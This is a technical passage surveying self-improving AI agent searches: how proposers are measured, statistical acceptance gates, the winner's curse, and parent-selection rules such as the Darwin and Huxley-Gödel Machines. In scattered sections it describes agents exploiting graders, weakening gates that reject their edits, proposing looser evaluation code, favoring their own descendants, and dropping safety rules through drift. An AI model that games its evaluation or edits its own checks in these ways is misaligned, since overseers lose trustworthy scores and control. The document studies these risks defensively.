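The starting agent scored zero on yes-or-no questions, where guessing should get about half right, because its answers did not have the required format. In most runs with a fixed proposer, the search never solved that problem, so the fixed proposer is a weak baseline. The comparison with the hand-rewritten prompt is more demanding, and its differences were not statistically significant. Without human help, the editable proposer seems to have done roughly what an engineer did by adapting the prompt.

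### Measuring the proposer

A rising task score cannot show whether the proposer has improved, because a search with a mediocre proposer also makes progress if it runs for long enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduce a measure called *improvement@k*, or imp@k. It starts with a proposer M, a task agent A and a new task. M produces up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. If A* is the one with the best score on a validation set, and S is the score on separate test tasks, then

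imp@k = S(A*) − S(A)

M stays frozen throughout, so the result reflects its present ability and not what it might become by rewriting itself.

They applied the measure to grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, a field none of the agents had worked in. The agent sees the problem, a candidate solution, reference solutions and guidelines, and gives a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7. Accuracy is the share of grades that match human experts' grades. The transferred parts came from hyperagents in the earlier runs on papers and robots. Each row gives the median of five runs, with k = 50.

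| Transferred from earlier runs | imp@50 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Proposer only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came with the proposer. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, imp@50 was 0.0, even though those agents had done well on the paper and robot tasks. So a line of agents can get much better at its tasks without getting better at improving agents in a new field, which the original assumption did not account for.

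The transferred proposers had added tools for their own work. One recorded every generation's scores and calculated whether recent versions were better than older ones. Another stored conclusions and plans. According to one entry from the paper-review runs, generation 55 was the most accurate at 63 percent but too harsh, accepting only a quarter of papers, while generation 64 was better balanced at 61 percent. The entry included a recommendation to combine the two. After generation 66 accepted 94 percent of papers and accuracy fell to 52 percent, another entry listed an overcorrection in the previous version as the cause. The GPT-4 designer in Meta Agent Search also had a complete list of past designs and scores, but no notes on why they had succeeded or failed.

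The size of the transfer effect is hard to interpret because the starting agents again scored zero on grading due to their output format, so a proposer that fixes the format gains a lot at once. The head start also shrank over time. When the hyperagents could rewrite their proposers for 200 rounds, those with a transferred start reached 0.640 and those without reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. An existing hand-designed grader scored 0.670. A search that began from that grader with a transferred proposer reached 0.700 and raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent.

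Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The task sets were finite, and the models, the evaluation and the choice of parents did not change. Acceleration would mean that each better proposer produces a still better one at a growing rate. The experiment compares proposers before and after one period of search, so it can show that they improved but not that the pace of improvement increased.

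### Selection through successors

With a fixed designer, a design influences later designs only as an example to read or copy. When agents write their own successors, a design's features also affect how many working children it has and how good they are. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, 39 of the 80 children could no longer edit code, so they had no descendants. The rule for choosing parents makes agents that already have several children less likely to be picked. But an agent that writes good successors still fills the archive with capable children, which become parents in turn.

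This gives a feature a second way to spread. The performance tracker doesn't grade mathematics solutions, so any advantage it gives an agent must come through the successors that agent writes. In Sober's terms, there would be selection for the tracker because of its effect on successors. But Zhang and colleagues credit the tracker and the memory from reading the code, and the transfer experiment moved the whole proposer at once. Showing that the tracker mattered would require removing it alone.

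Some experimenters deliberately select agents for their ability to produce better descendants. Zhang and colleagues chose which hyperagents to transfer by looking at how much each one's descendants had improved on it, giving less weight to gains that came many generations later. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the results of an agent's descendants to choose which agent to modify next.

This kind of filter can preserve traits that the benchmark doesn't measure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can edit the code that logs its work, and o1 needs those logs to diagnose failures. An agent that stopped writing them might score just as well, but its children would probably be worse because o1 would have less information. The filter also works against anything that hinders self-modification. A child that acquired a rule against changing its own source files would still pass the first ten tasks,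 which involve other people's projects, and join the archive, perhaps with an excellent score. But if it obeyed the rule, it would never produce a modified child, so every later agent would descend from one without the rule.

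## Deciding whether a new design is better

Most acceptance gates test a new design on a few dozen tasks, because every extra task requires another run of the agent. If an agent solves 40 percent of the tasks it might face, its score on a sample of 60 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A gate can therefore keep a new design that is no better than the one it came from, or reject one that is better. Making the gate stricter reduces the first error but increases the second.

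### The greedy gate and the paired test

The *greedy gate* keeps the child if it solves more tasks than the parent. A *paired test* requires more evidence. Both designs attempt the same tasks, and the test counts only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. A counted task is a win if the child solved it and a loss if the parent did. If the two designs are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely. The usual version, the exact McNemar test, calculates the probability that the child would get at least this many wins by luck, and keeps the child if that probability is 5 percent or less. Five wins and no losses is enough (1 in 32), but four wins and no losses is not (1 in 16). With one loss the child needs seven wins, and with two losses it needs nine.

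So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, give an approximation for how often each gate accepts a child. Let g be the child's true gain in success rate, n the number of tasks, and σ the standard deviation of the difference on a single task, which is 1 if only the child solves it, −1 if only the parent does, and 0 otherwise. Then

z = g√n / σ

P(greedy accepts) ≈ Φ(z)

P(paired test accepts) ≈ Φ(z − 1.645)

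where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 1.645 is the value it exceeds 5 percent of the time. Take a gain of 0.15 with σ = 0.5, which means that the child alone solves about 21 percent of tasks and the parent alone about 6 percent.

| Tasks | z | Greedy accepts | Paired test accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.34 | 91% | 38% |
| 40 | 1.90 | 97% | 60% |
| 120 | 3.29 | over 99% | 95% |

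A paired test on 20 tasks usually misses a 15-point improvement, which most engineers would be pleased to get. The formula overstates the chance of detection because the test can only count whole tasks. An exact calculation for the same example gives an 18 percent chance of detecting the improvement with 20 tasks and 46 percent with 40.

### Drift and selection

The greedy gate also accepts many edits that do nothing. To measure this, So and colleagues compared repeated runs of identical scaffolds, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on batches of 40 AppWorld tasks. The greedy gate accepted these empty edits 40.0 percent of the time, a single-run version of the two-group rule from *Self-Harness* 32.3 percent, and the paired test 1.3 percent. Over 80 rounds of empty edits, the greedy gate would accept about 32 and the paired test about one. Larger batches move the greedy gate's acceptance rate for empty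 edits closer to one half, because ties become rarer.

So and colleagues borrow two terms from population genetics. The lineage changes by *drift* when z is near zero and noise decides which edits survive, and by *selection* when z is large and the gate keeps an edit because it truly raises the score. Drift matters because an edit that doesn't affect the score may still have other effects, such as removing a safety rule that another rule duplicates. A paired test limits drift, but it doesn't prevent selection for edits that raise the score while harming something unscored. A larger batch strengthens that selection because the smallest gain the test can detect shrinks roughly in proportion to σ/√n.

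They also replayed two edits with known gains on batches of 40 tasks. The greedy gate accepted the edit with a gain of 0.275 every time, and the exact paired test accepted it 91 percent of the time. For the edit with a gain of 0.075, the rates were 96 and 8 percent. That gain is three tasks in 40, and the paired test needs at least five wins to accept an edit. Relaxing the test's significance threshold from 5 to 20 percent raised acceptance of the smaller edit to 54 percent, but also raised acceptance of nearly neutral deletions from 4 to 17 percent.

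Several hundred decisions logged in their search loops show the same trade-off. When separate calibration runs had estimated that an edit had a negative effect, the greedy gate accepted it 31 percent of the time and the paired test 2 percent. When the estimated effect was positive with a z-score of at least 1.645, the greedy gate accepted the edit 86 percent of the time and the paired test 50 percent.

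### The winner's curse

Choosing the highest-scoring of many designs adds an upward bias to its score. Suppose a search produces 80 designs that all truly solve 40 percent of tasks, and scores each on its own sample of 60 tasks. Most scores will fall within about 6 points of 40 percent, but the highest of 80 such scores lies on average 2.4 standard errors above the mean, so the best design will appear to solve about 55 percent. When it is tested on new tasks, its score will fall back to about 40 percent. This effect is called the *winner's curse* or the optimizer's curse.

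Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive its size when candidates also differ in true quality. Let s be the standard deviation of their true effects, e that of the measurement error peculiar to each candidate, and κ the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for four candidates, about 2.43 for 80). On fresh tasks, the score of the best-looking candidate exceeds its true value by an average of

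(1 − h²) · κ · √(s² + e²), where h² = s² / (s² + e²).

In the example, s is zero, so the whole 15-point lead is luck. If true success rates also varied with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the winner would lead the average by about 22 points, and half of that lead would be real. In practice, candidates are often rewrites of one parent and succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. The errors they share don't affect which one wins, so e is smaller than the error of a single score suggests.

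Hu and Tang tested this on loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, with four candidates per round. The tasks were classifying questions by type (TREC), classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). In some runs, they also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current version.

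The main study used hypotheses fixed in advance and ran greedy loops with eight random seeds in each of four settings. With a search set of 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On TREC, the larger set also led to better instructions, raising the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference.

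The bias also appears in GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier. With 16 validation items, its own scores rose by 38.8 points on TREC, compared with 19.2 on held-out data, and by 18.8 points on Banking77, compared with 1.2. GEPA uses these scores to choose among prompts, but its published results come from separate test sets. In Hu and Tang's own loops, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

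Most loops reuse the same tasks every round, which complicates the effect. Suppose a parent that truly solves 40 percent of tasks scored 50 percent by luck. A child that truly solves 45 percent, and does not share the luck, will usually lose to it. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. It blocks real improvements, but it also makes false ones less likely to be accepted, because a child that is no better than its parent needs more luck to win. Their data fit this account. With 16 items, the measured gains from edits accepted against a parent that had already won a round were 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh tasks. However, they did not isolate the cause, and in one small exploratory test, drawing new tasks each round did not improve the final result.

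### Stricter gates and what they miss

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a gate that replaces the fixed number of tasks with a betting game. The gate starts with one unit of wealth. Each task that only the child solves multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each that only the parent solves halves it. The gate accepts the child as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the child is no better than the parent, the wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The gate can therefore check after every task and stop early without invalidating the test. This flexibility reduces statistical power, since the child needs eight straight wins where the exact test needs five. The 5 percent limit applies to each child separately, so a long run can still accumulate false acceptances.

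In one experiment, small Qwen models began with a harmful instruction in their prompts, so removing it was a large, known improvement. Of the changes the greedy gate accepted, 30 to 42 percent brought no benefit on separate tasks. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18 percent fewer evaluations. When no such improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly, the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. When the planted improvement was worth only 0.18, PACE gained 0.14 and the greedy gate gained the full 0.18. Simulations by So and colleagues suggest that PACE would miss more of the gain from realistic edits. In those simulations, a similar betting test accepted an improvement worth 0.275 in 77 percent of cases and one worth 0.075 in 2 percent.

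An average score can also hide what an edit breaks. A child that fixes eleven tasks and breaks ten scores better than its parent, so the greedy gate keeps it. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts wins w and regressions ℓ separately and weights each regression by λ ≥ 1. Its gate accepts an edit only if w exceeds λℓ, the wins are statistically reliable, and the edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks the parent solved. The weight also makes the statistical test stricter, since wins must make up significantly more than λ/(1 + λ) of the tasks on which the two designs differ. At λ = 2 this share is two thirds, and even an edit with no regressions needs eight wins.

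SAGE was tested on agents that rewrite a document of working instructions, with four models and five benchmarks. Under the greedy gate, accepted edits broke between 2.4 and 45.6 percent of the tasks already solved. SAGE lowered this figure in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and left it unchanged in the other. Final scores were higher in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. Counting wins and regressions task by task accounted for 6.20 points of this gain, and the significance test added 2.53. Because the test uses only the counts of wins and losses, it can miss a small but consistent improvement.

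Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, measure the noise by scoring the unchanged scaffold several times before the search begins to see how much its score varies. On 89 command-line tasks, each run twice, the difference was three passes out of 178. The gate rejects any candidate that falls more than this amount below the best score so far. In the coding search, a candidate whose gain is within the noise must also save tokens or add a new kind of component. In the first round, the gate accepted a candidate that gained seven passes and rejected one that gained three but cost 26 percent more to run.

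With this gate and some limits on the proposer, a search on legal work accepted edits from only 4 of 32 candidates. The score on the search set rose by 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 for a search without the restrictions. On three other office-work benchmarks, however, the restricted search gained 3.9 points on average and the unrestricted one 0.6. A second run gave almost the same result. The gains that the strict gate blocked therefore seem to have carried over little beyond the search set. Removing only the acceptance rules cut the gain on the other benchmarks to 1.3 points, but those rules include a cost limit and a critic that rejects benchmark-specific edits, so the noise band may explain only part of the difference.

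Hu and Tang's results are less favorable to strict gates. None of the rules they tested beat the greedy gate over whole runs. With 16 items, the McNemar test reduced the held-out gain on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger, more than half of the greedy gate's gain. A rule that chose the best candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind the greedy gate, a difference that could be due to chance. The harm ZayxShawn observed from greedy acceptance also did not appear in the preregistered runs. On Banking77, the greedy loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same.

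The disagreement is partly about what the proposer supplies. If μ is the average true effect of a proposed edit and each candidate's error is independent, Hu and Tang show that the best threshold for a single round is

τ* = −μ · e² / s²

If the average edit lowers the score by 2 points, e = 6 and s = 3, a gate should require a measured gain of 8 points. If edits have no effect on average, the threshold is zero and the greedy gate is already the best choice. Wang, Xia and colleagues' optimizer often broke tasks that worked, so a strict gate had many harmful edits to reject. On TREC, by contrast, the first rewrite of a poor instruction was usually a real improvement, and a test on 16 items was likely to reject it. The formula covers only one round and doesn't account for lock-in.

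A search can improve a scaffold even when its gate doesn't test the score, as Xu's did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Three separate searches ended within a point of each other on held-out tasks, all more than 4.5 points above the starting scaffold. Each round used new tasks, so no design could benefit from earlier luck on the same ones. But such a search relies heavily on the proposer's judgment, and GPT-5.6 Luna's scaffold got worse under the same gate.

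### A guarantee for the whole search

The tests above control errors for one child at a time. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask what would protect an entire run. They treat the agent as a predictor and consider the family of all predictors that its self-modifications could reach. They measure this family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. They prove that the agent can learn reliably from a finite amount of data, whatever the data's distribution, if and only if this capacity is finite. An agent that keeps adding capacity to fit its current data can therefore make a learnable problem unlearnable, even though every step looks like an improvement.

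Their remedy accepts a new design only if it meets two conditions. The design must belong to a family, fixed in advance, with capacity of at most K. It must also reduce the error on n validation examples by at least 2ε + τ, where ε grows roughly as √((K + log(1/δ))/n) and δ is the accepted probability that validation error differs from true error by more than ε. With high probability, each accepted design then reduces the true error by at least τ, however often the search reuses the validation set. This also limits how many designs can be accepted. If the error starts at 60 percent and the lowest possible error is 20 percent, a τ of 2 percentage points allows at most 20 accepted designs.

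The gate requires a very wide margin. With K = 10, δ = 0.05, 1,000 validation examples and the formula's unspecified constant set to 1, ε is about 0.11, and the gate rejects any improvement smaller than 23 points. Few agent searches have 1,000 tasks or produce improvements that large. The theorem also assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, and no one knows how to calculate the VC dimension of a language model with an editable scaffold. The theorem is more useful for explaining why validation gains alone cannot guarantee progress than as a gate to install.

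The guarantee also fails if the agent can change the gate. An agent seeking a higher score has a reason to weaken a rule that rejects its edits. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the gate to preserve the same limit on capacity. The last option needs another gate to check those edits, and they do not solve this regress.

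## Choosing parents from an archive

Always modifying the highest-scoring design so far makes sense only if that design is also the best starting point. Its score may be partly luck (the winner's curse). A useful change may also lower the score until a second change is made. For example, an agent may misuse a new editing tool until the prompt explains it. A feature that failed in one form may work in another, but the search can discover this only by going back to a design without that feature.

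Zhang and colleagues report that in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. They also found that different versions of the same finer-grained editing tool led to very different scores. A search that discarded every design that scored below the current best would have ended the best agent's lineage at round 4, although it might have found another successful one.

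### The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule

The program gives every agent in the archive a weight:

w = s × h

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(score − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + number of working children)

It divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get a probability, then draws the parents at random using those probabilities. Only an agent with a perfect score is ineligible.

The first factor rises steeply with the score, from 0.047 at 20 percent to 0.27 at 40 percent and 0.50 at 50 percent. The second factor halves an agent's weight after its first working child and reduces it further with each additional one. The search is therefore almost as likely to pick an agent that scores 20 percent and has no working children, with a weight of 0.047, as one that scores 50 percent and has nine, with a weight of 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.050.

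Zhang and colleagues call h a "novelty bonus", but it depends only on how many working children an agent has. An agent that behaves exactly like ten others gets the full bonus if it has no working children yet. Novelty search, discussed in the next section, instead compares what designs do. Because only working children count, an agent whose edits always break its successors keeps h = 1 no matter how often it is chosen. This could waste many rounds, since nearly half of the children in the SWE-bench run could no longer edit code.

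In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed midpoint of 0.5 in the first factor with the average score of the three best agents. With the old midpoint, agents scoring 80 and 90 percent get nearly the same s, 0.95 and 0.98, so the rule barely distinguishes them. If the three best agents average 90 percent, the new midpoint gives them 0.27 and 0.50.

### How much the archive contributed

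Zhang and colleagues compared the full Darwin Gödel Machine with three reduced versions.

| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branching from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed proposer, with archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did far worse than the others, but it also ignored scores when choosing the next agent. Each working child replaced its parent even if it scored lower. The second row is a fairer test of keeping weaker designs, because that search could still return to an earlier agent, but only to the best one. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot.

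These gaps come from very few runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, and the SWE-bench figures appear to come from one run per version. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyzes the public logs, which contain one run on each benchmark for the full system, the fixed proposer and the version without an archive. A typical edit in the full SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The edits also showed no special tendency to fix the failures that prompted them. Across the six runs, 12 of 145 edits did so, compared with 16.4 expected if the edits had no particular connection to those failures.

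He then simulated the SWE-bench searches using edits that neither helped nor hurt on average. The simulations kept the real rules for choosing parents and admitting children, and took the spread of edit effects and the share of working children from the logs. The median best scores were close to the real results: 51 percent compared with 50 for the full system, 44 with 39 for the fixed proposer, and 24 with 23 without an archive. Because the settings came from the same runs the simulations were compared with, this shows only that selection among undirected edits could have produced the real scores, and doesn't establish that it did.

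The simulations also suggest how much repeated runs might vary. Nine in ten simulated runs of the full system ended between 37 and 65 percent, a range that includes the 39.7 percent from always branching from the best agent. Without an archive, the range was 23 to 27 percent. So there is fairly strong evidence that scores should influence the choice of parent, but not for branching from weaker agents.

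### A parent's score and its descendants' scores

A high-scoring parent gives its child a better starting point. In the full SWE-bench run, He found that a 10-point difference between parents was associated with a difference of about 6.5 points between their children. But edits to better parents did not raise the score by more than edits to worse ones. A parent's score is therefore a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve.

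In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) call the second problem the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch". In finished searches by the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, they compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants and found correlations between 0.27 and 0.44 on subsets of SWE-bench and Polyglot.

This measurement could overstate the mismatch for two reasons. First, noise in an agent's score weakens any correlation with it. Second, early agents tend to score low but have had the most time to produce descendants, and the best score among an agent's descendants is likely to be higher when there are more of them. The first agent is the extreme case, since every other agent descends from it.

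*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison, using the same process to modify agents from four existing pools. The highest-scoring agent did not yield the largest average improvement in any of the pools. This is partly expected, because a top scorer has less room to improve and its score is more likely to include good luck. An agent can also yield smaller improvements than others and still have the best children.

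### Clade metaproductivity

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its *clade*, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Its *clade metaproductivity* (CMP) is the expected quality of the best agent that the clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′) ], over every a′ in the clade of a in the final tree

Here T is the current tree of agents, U is an agent's true success rate, and the expectation covers the ways in which the search might continue. No one can observe this directly, so the program estimates it from all the tests that members of the clade have taken so far:

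estimated CMP(a) = clade successes / (clade successes + clade failures)

Suppose agent A solved 24 of 60 tasks and its two children solved 30 and 33. Agent B solved 27, but its children solved 18 and 21. B has a higher score than A, 45 percent compared with 40. But A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, solved 48 percent of its tasks, while B's solved 37 percent, so A looks like the better parent.

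The definition concerns the best future agent, but the estimate averages past results. To bring the two closer, the program gives more tests to agents that do well, so they count for more in the average. Pooling the tests also reduces noise, which may explain part of the estimate's advantage over an agent's own score.

The program chooses parents by *Thompson sampling*, a standard way of dividing effort between options that look good and options about which little is known. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

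Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

where S and F are the clade's successes and failures, and modifies the agent with the highest draw. With few tests the distribution is wide, so an uncertain agent sometimes draws a high number. At the start of a search τ is 1, and an agent with no tests is equally likely to draw any number from 0 to 1. It would beat agent A's clade about 52 percent of the time. The value of τ is the total budget divided by what remains, so the draws become less random as the search nears its end.

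The program tests and modifies agents in separate steps. It adds an agent whenever the number of agents is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of task attempts so far, which gives about 55 agents after 800 attempts. Otherwise it tests an existing agent on one more task, chosen by Thompson sampling on each agent's own test record. A new agent that fails its first few tasks therefore doesn't use up a full round of tests.

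### The theorem and the results

Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a program with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the quality of the final agent matters.
- The test environment resets after each trial, so the time of a test and earlier events don't affect its expected result.
- The budget is finite and known, and each modification costs exactly one unit.
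- Searching for proofs costs nothing, and the machine fully knows the utility function.

The proof uses the fact that, at each step, this version of the Gödel machine chooses only between the current parent and its new child. It can't return to earlier agents, so every agent it can still reach is in the clade of the one it chooses. The CMP of each option is therefore the expected quality of the final result, and the machine chooses the option with the higher CMP, keeping the parent if they are equal.

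The theorem does not establish how close the estimate comes to the true CMP, or that CMP is the right guide for a search with an archive, where the final agent can come from any branch. If one clade contains an agent that scores 55 percent, extending another clade whose agents can never score above 50 percent gains nothing, however high its CMP. The paper defines a broader quantity, *global metaproductivity*, that takes the whole tree into account, but describes it as too hard to estimate.

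In the main experiment, all three systems started from the same agent and had 800 task attempts.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks on SWE-bench. Its advantage in speed is much larger, but that can't all come from choosing better parents, because it also creates and tests agents in parallel without waiting for whole batches to finish. In a larger search with 8,000 attempts across all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it raised the score of an agent running on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent.

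### Later search rules

The Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu and colleagues keeps this Thompson sampling but also uses the archive for comparison, so an archived agent can help the search without ever becoming a parent. After drawing a parent, the program chooses at random among whichever of its three kinds of evidence the archive can supply. When it compares two lineages on one task, it may edit the other agent instead of the one it drew. If only one of them solved the task, it edits the one that failed, and if neither did, it edits the one from the better lineage.

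Comparing attempts can narrow down the cause of a failure. If an agent fails a task that depends on eight parts of its scaffold, any of the eight could be at fault. If the same fault also caused a failure on a second task, and the tasks share only two of those parts, the fault must be in one of those two. Liu and colleagues prove in a simplified model that sound comparisons make a successful repair more likely. In simulations where comparisons gave no such advantage, their system did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

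Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, replace some of the testing with a language model that judges code. The judge compares each new agent's source files with those of up to ten strong agents, without seeing any tasks or scores. A Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for turning wins and losses into a ranking, combines its verdicts. The probability of choosing agent i as a parent is then proportional to

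exp(−α · judge rank − β · accuracy rank) / (1 + v)^η

where v is the number of times the program has already chosen that agent, and α, β and η set the strength of each term. Because v also counts attempts that failed, an agent that produces only broken children loses weight, unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6.

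On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent from a search with GPT-5.4 as the judge solved 35.1 percent of tasks, and three repeat runs ranged from 32.0 to 35.6 percent. A single search without a judge reached 29.8 percent. In one search, the judge rated agent 17 highest, although several others had scored higher, and a child of agent 17 became the best agent found.

The judge also caught a failure that the scores did not show. In a search on command-line tasks, the top-scoring agent solved 19 of 50 tasks but averaged 28.1 percent over three runs of the full benchmark, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2 percent. The judge had noticed that the agent's main new feature was switched off by default and that its rewritten shell tool was likely to cause errors. The agent the judge preferred solved only 18 of the 50 tasks but averaged 36.7 percent on the full benchmark.

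A search can also keep weaker designs as possible parents by looking at where each one is strong. *SpecForge* (2026) compares pass rates on each part of the program and drops a design only if another does at least as well on every part and better on at least one. Designs that lead on more parts are more likely to become parents, much as GEPA favors prompts that lead on more tasks.

### Letting the system edit the rule

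The main *Hyperagents* experiments did not let agents control how parents were chosen, partly to prevent them from gaming the evaluator. In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the newest agent in the archive choose the next parents using its own code, which each generation could rewrite. They ran each version five times on the paper-review and robot tasks.

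| Parent selection | Median test score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Edited by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| Designed by hand | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In every run, the agents soon wrote a version of a textbook method that adds a bonus to the score of agents with few children. Later versions also gave bonuses for diversity and recency, or explored more when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the added complexity made the rules too sensitive.

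*Organon* (2026), a search system for scientific problems, also has an agent that revises the rule for choosing parents during the search. In one search, the agent gave extra weight to candidates that differed structurally from the leader. It later found that only the leader's lineage was still improving, so it dropped the bonus and multiplied the leader's weight by 2.5. Such changes can adapt the rule to the state of a particular search, which a formula fixed in advance can't do.

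But an editable rule for choosing parents can spread for reasons unrelated to its quality. Suppose an agent writes a rule that happens to favor its own descendants. Those descendants are then more likely to become parents, and they inherit the rule. Task scores would not directly penalize this, because they measure the agents, not how the search chooses among them.

### What the archive rewards

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents favors high scores and little-explored branches, but gives an agent no extra weight for writing good successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine credits an agent when its descendants succeed. This favors traits whose benefits appear late, including those that help a line of agents keep working after it edits itself. However, every agent in the line gets credit, whether or not its features contributed.

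Both rules treat a score gained by exploiting the grader like any other. If an exploit lifts an agent from 40 to 60 percent, its s in the Darwin Gödel Machine rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The penalty for having children applies to each agent separately. Once the agent has five working children that inherit the exploit and have no children of their own, the six have a combined weight of 3.8, compared with 0.73 for the first agent before it had children. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the exploit's false successes also make every ancestor look more productive. Fu and colleagues saw their system propose longer time limits and more retries in the evaluation code, and blocked those edits before they could enter the archive.

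An archive makes an exploit easier to undo if someone finds it. An engineer can trace the exploit back to the first agent that had it, delete that agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants), and restart from its parent. In a search guided by clade results, the engineer must also subtract the deleted agents' successes and failures from their ancestors' totals. Otherwise the search will keep favoring the branch where the exploit arose.

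## Rewarding novelty and diversity

The Darwin Gödel Machine's bonus for agents with few children spreads the search over many branches, but agents on different branches may still behave alike. A search can instead reward designs for how much they differ from earlier ones. This idea comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers develop programs and robot controllers through repeated variation and selection.

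### Novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studies problems where the score leads the search away from the solution, which the paper calls deception. In its main example, a small neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious score is how close the robot is to the goal when time runs out. But some dead ends lie close to the goal, and the correct route initially leads away from it. A search that follows this score therefore favors networks that steer the robot into those dead ends, where it gets stuck.

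Novelty search ignores the score when it chooses parents. For each candidate it records a *descriptor*, a short description of what the candidate did. In the maze this is the robot's final position. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance from its k nearest neighbors, which can come from the current population or from an archive of candidates that were highly novel when they appeared:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

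Here μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbors. A robot that stops in an unvisited corridor has a higher ρ than one that stops in a dead end where many robots have already stopped, even if the corridor is farther from the goal. The program breeds from the candidates with the highest ρ and checks whether one has reached the goal only so that it can end the search.

On the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the distance score and 4 for choosing parents at random. On the easier maze, novelty search and the distance score always succeeded, but the distance score needed about three times as many trials.

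Novelty search did much worse with some changes to the setup. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could wander off in endless new directions. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the distance score did no better, with 2. In the closed maze, they tried using distance to the goal as the descriptor, which made robots in different places look the same, and the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Making the position less precise did little harm. Even a four-by-four grid, the worst they tested, only tripled the number of trials. The descriptor can be coarse as long as it still distinguishes the intermediate steps that lead to a solution.

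The space of scaffolds is more like the open maze, because a proposer can keep rewording prompts and renaming functions forever without making a better agent. This is a good reason to combine novelty with a performance score.

### MAP-Elites

*Quality-diversity* search keeps the best example of each of many different kinds of solution. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a simple version called MAP-Elites. To use it on coding agents, an experimenter might choose as descriptors how many commands the agent runs per task and how often it asks the user before acting. Dividing each descriptor into ten ranges gives a grid of 100 cells.

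1. The program generates some starting designs, measures their scores and descriptors, and puts each design in the matching cell.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a modified copy of the design there.
3. It runs the copy and measures its score and descriptors.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, the copy takes it. If another design is already there, the program keeps the copy only if it scores higher, and discards the old champion.
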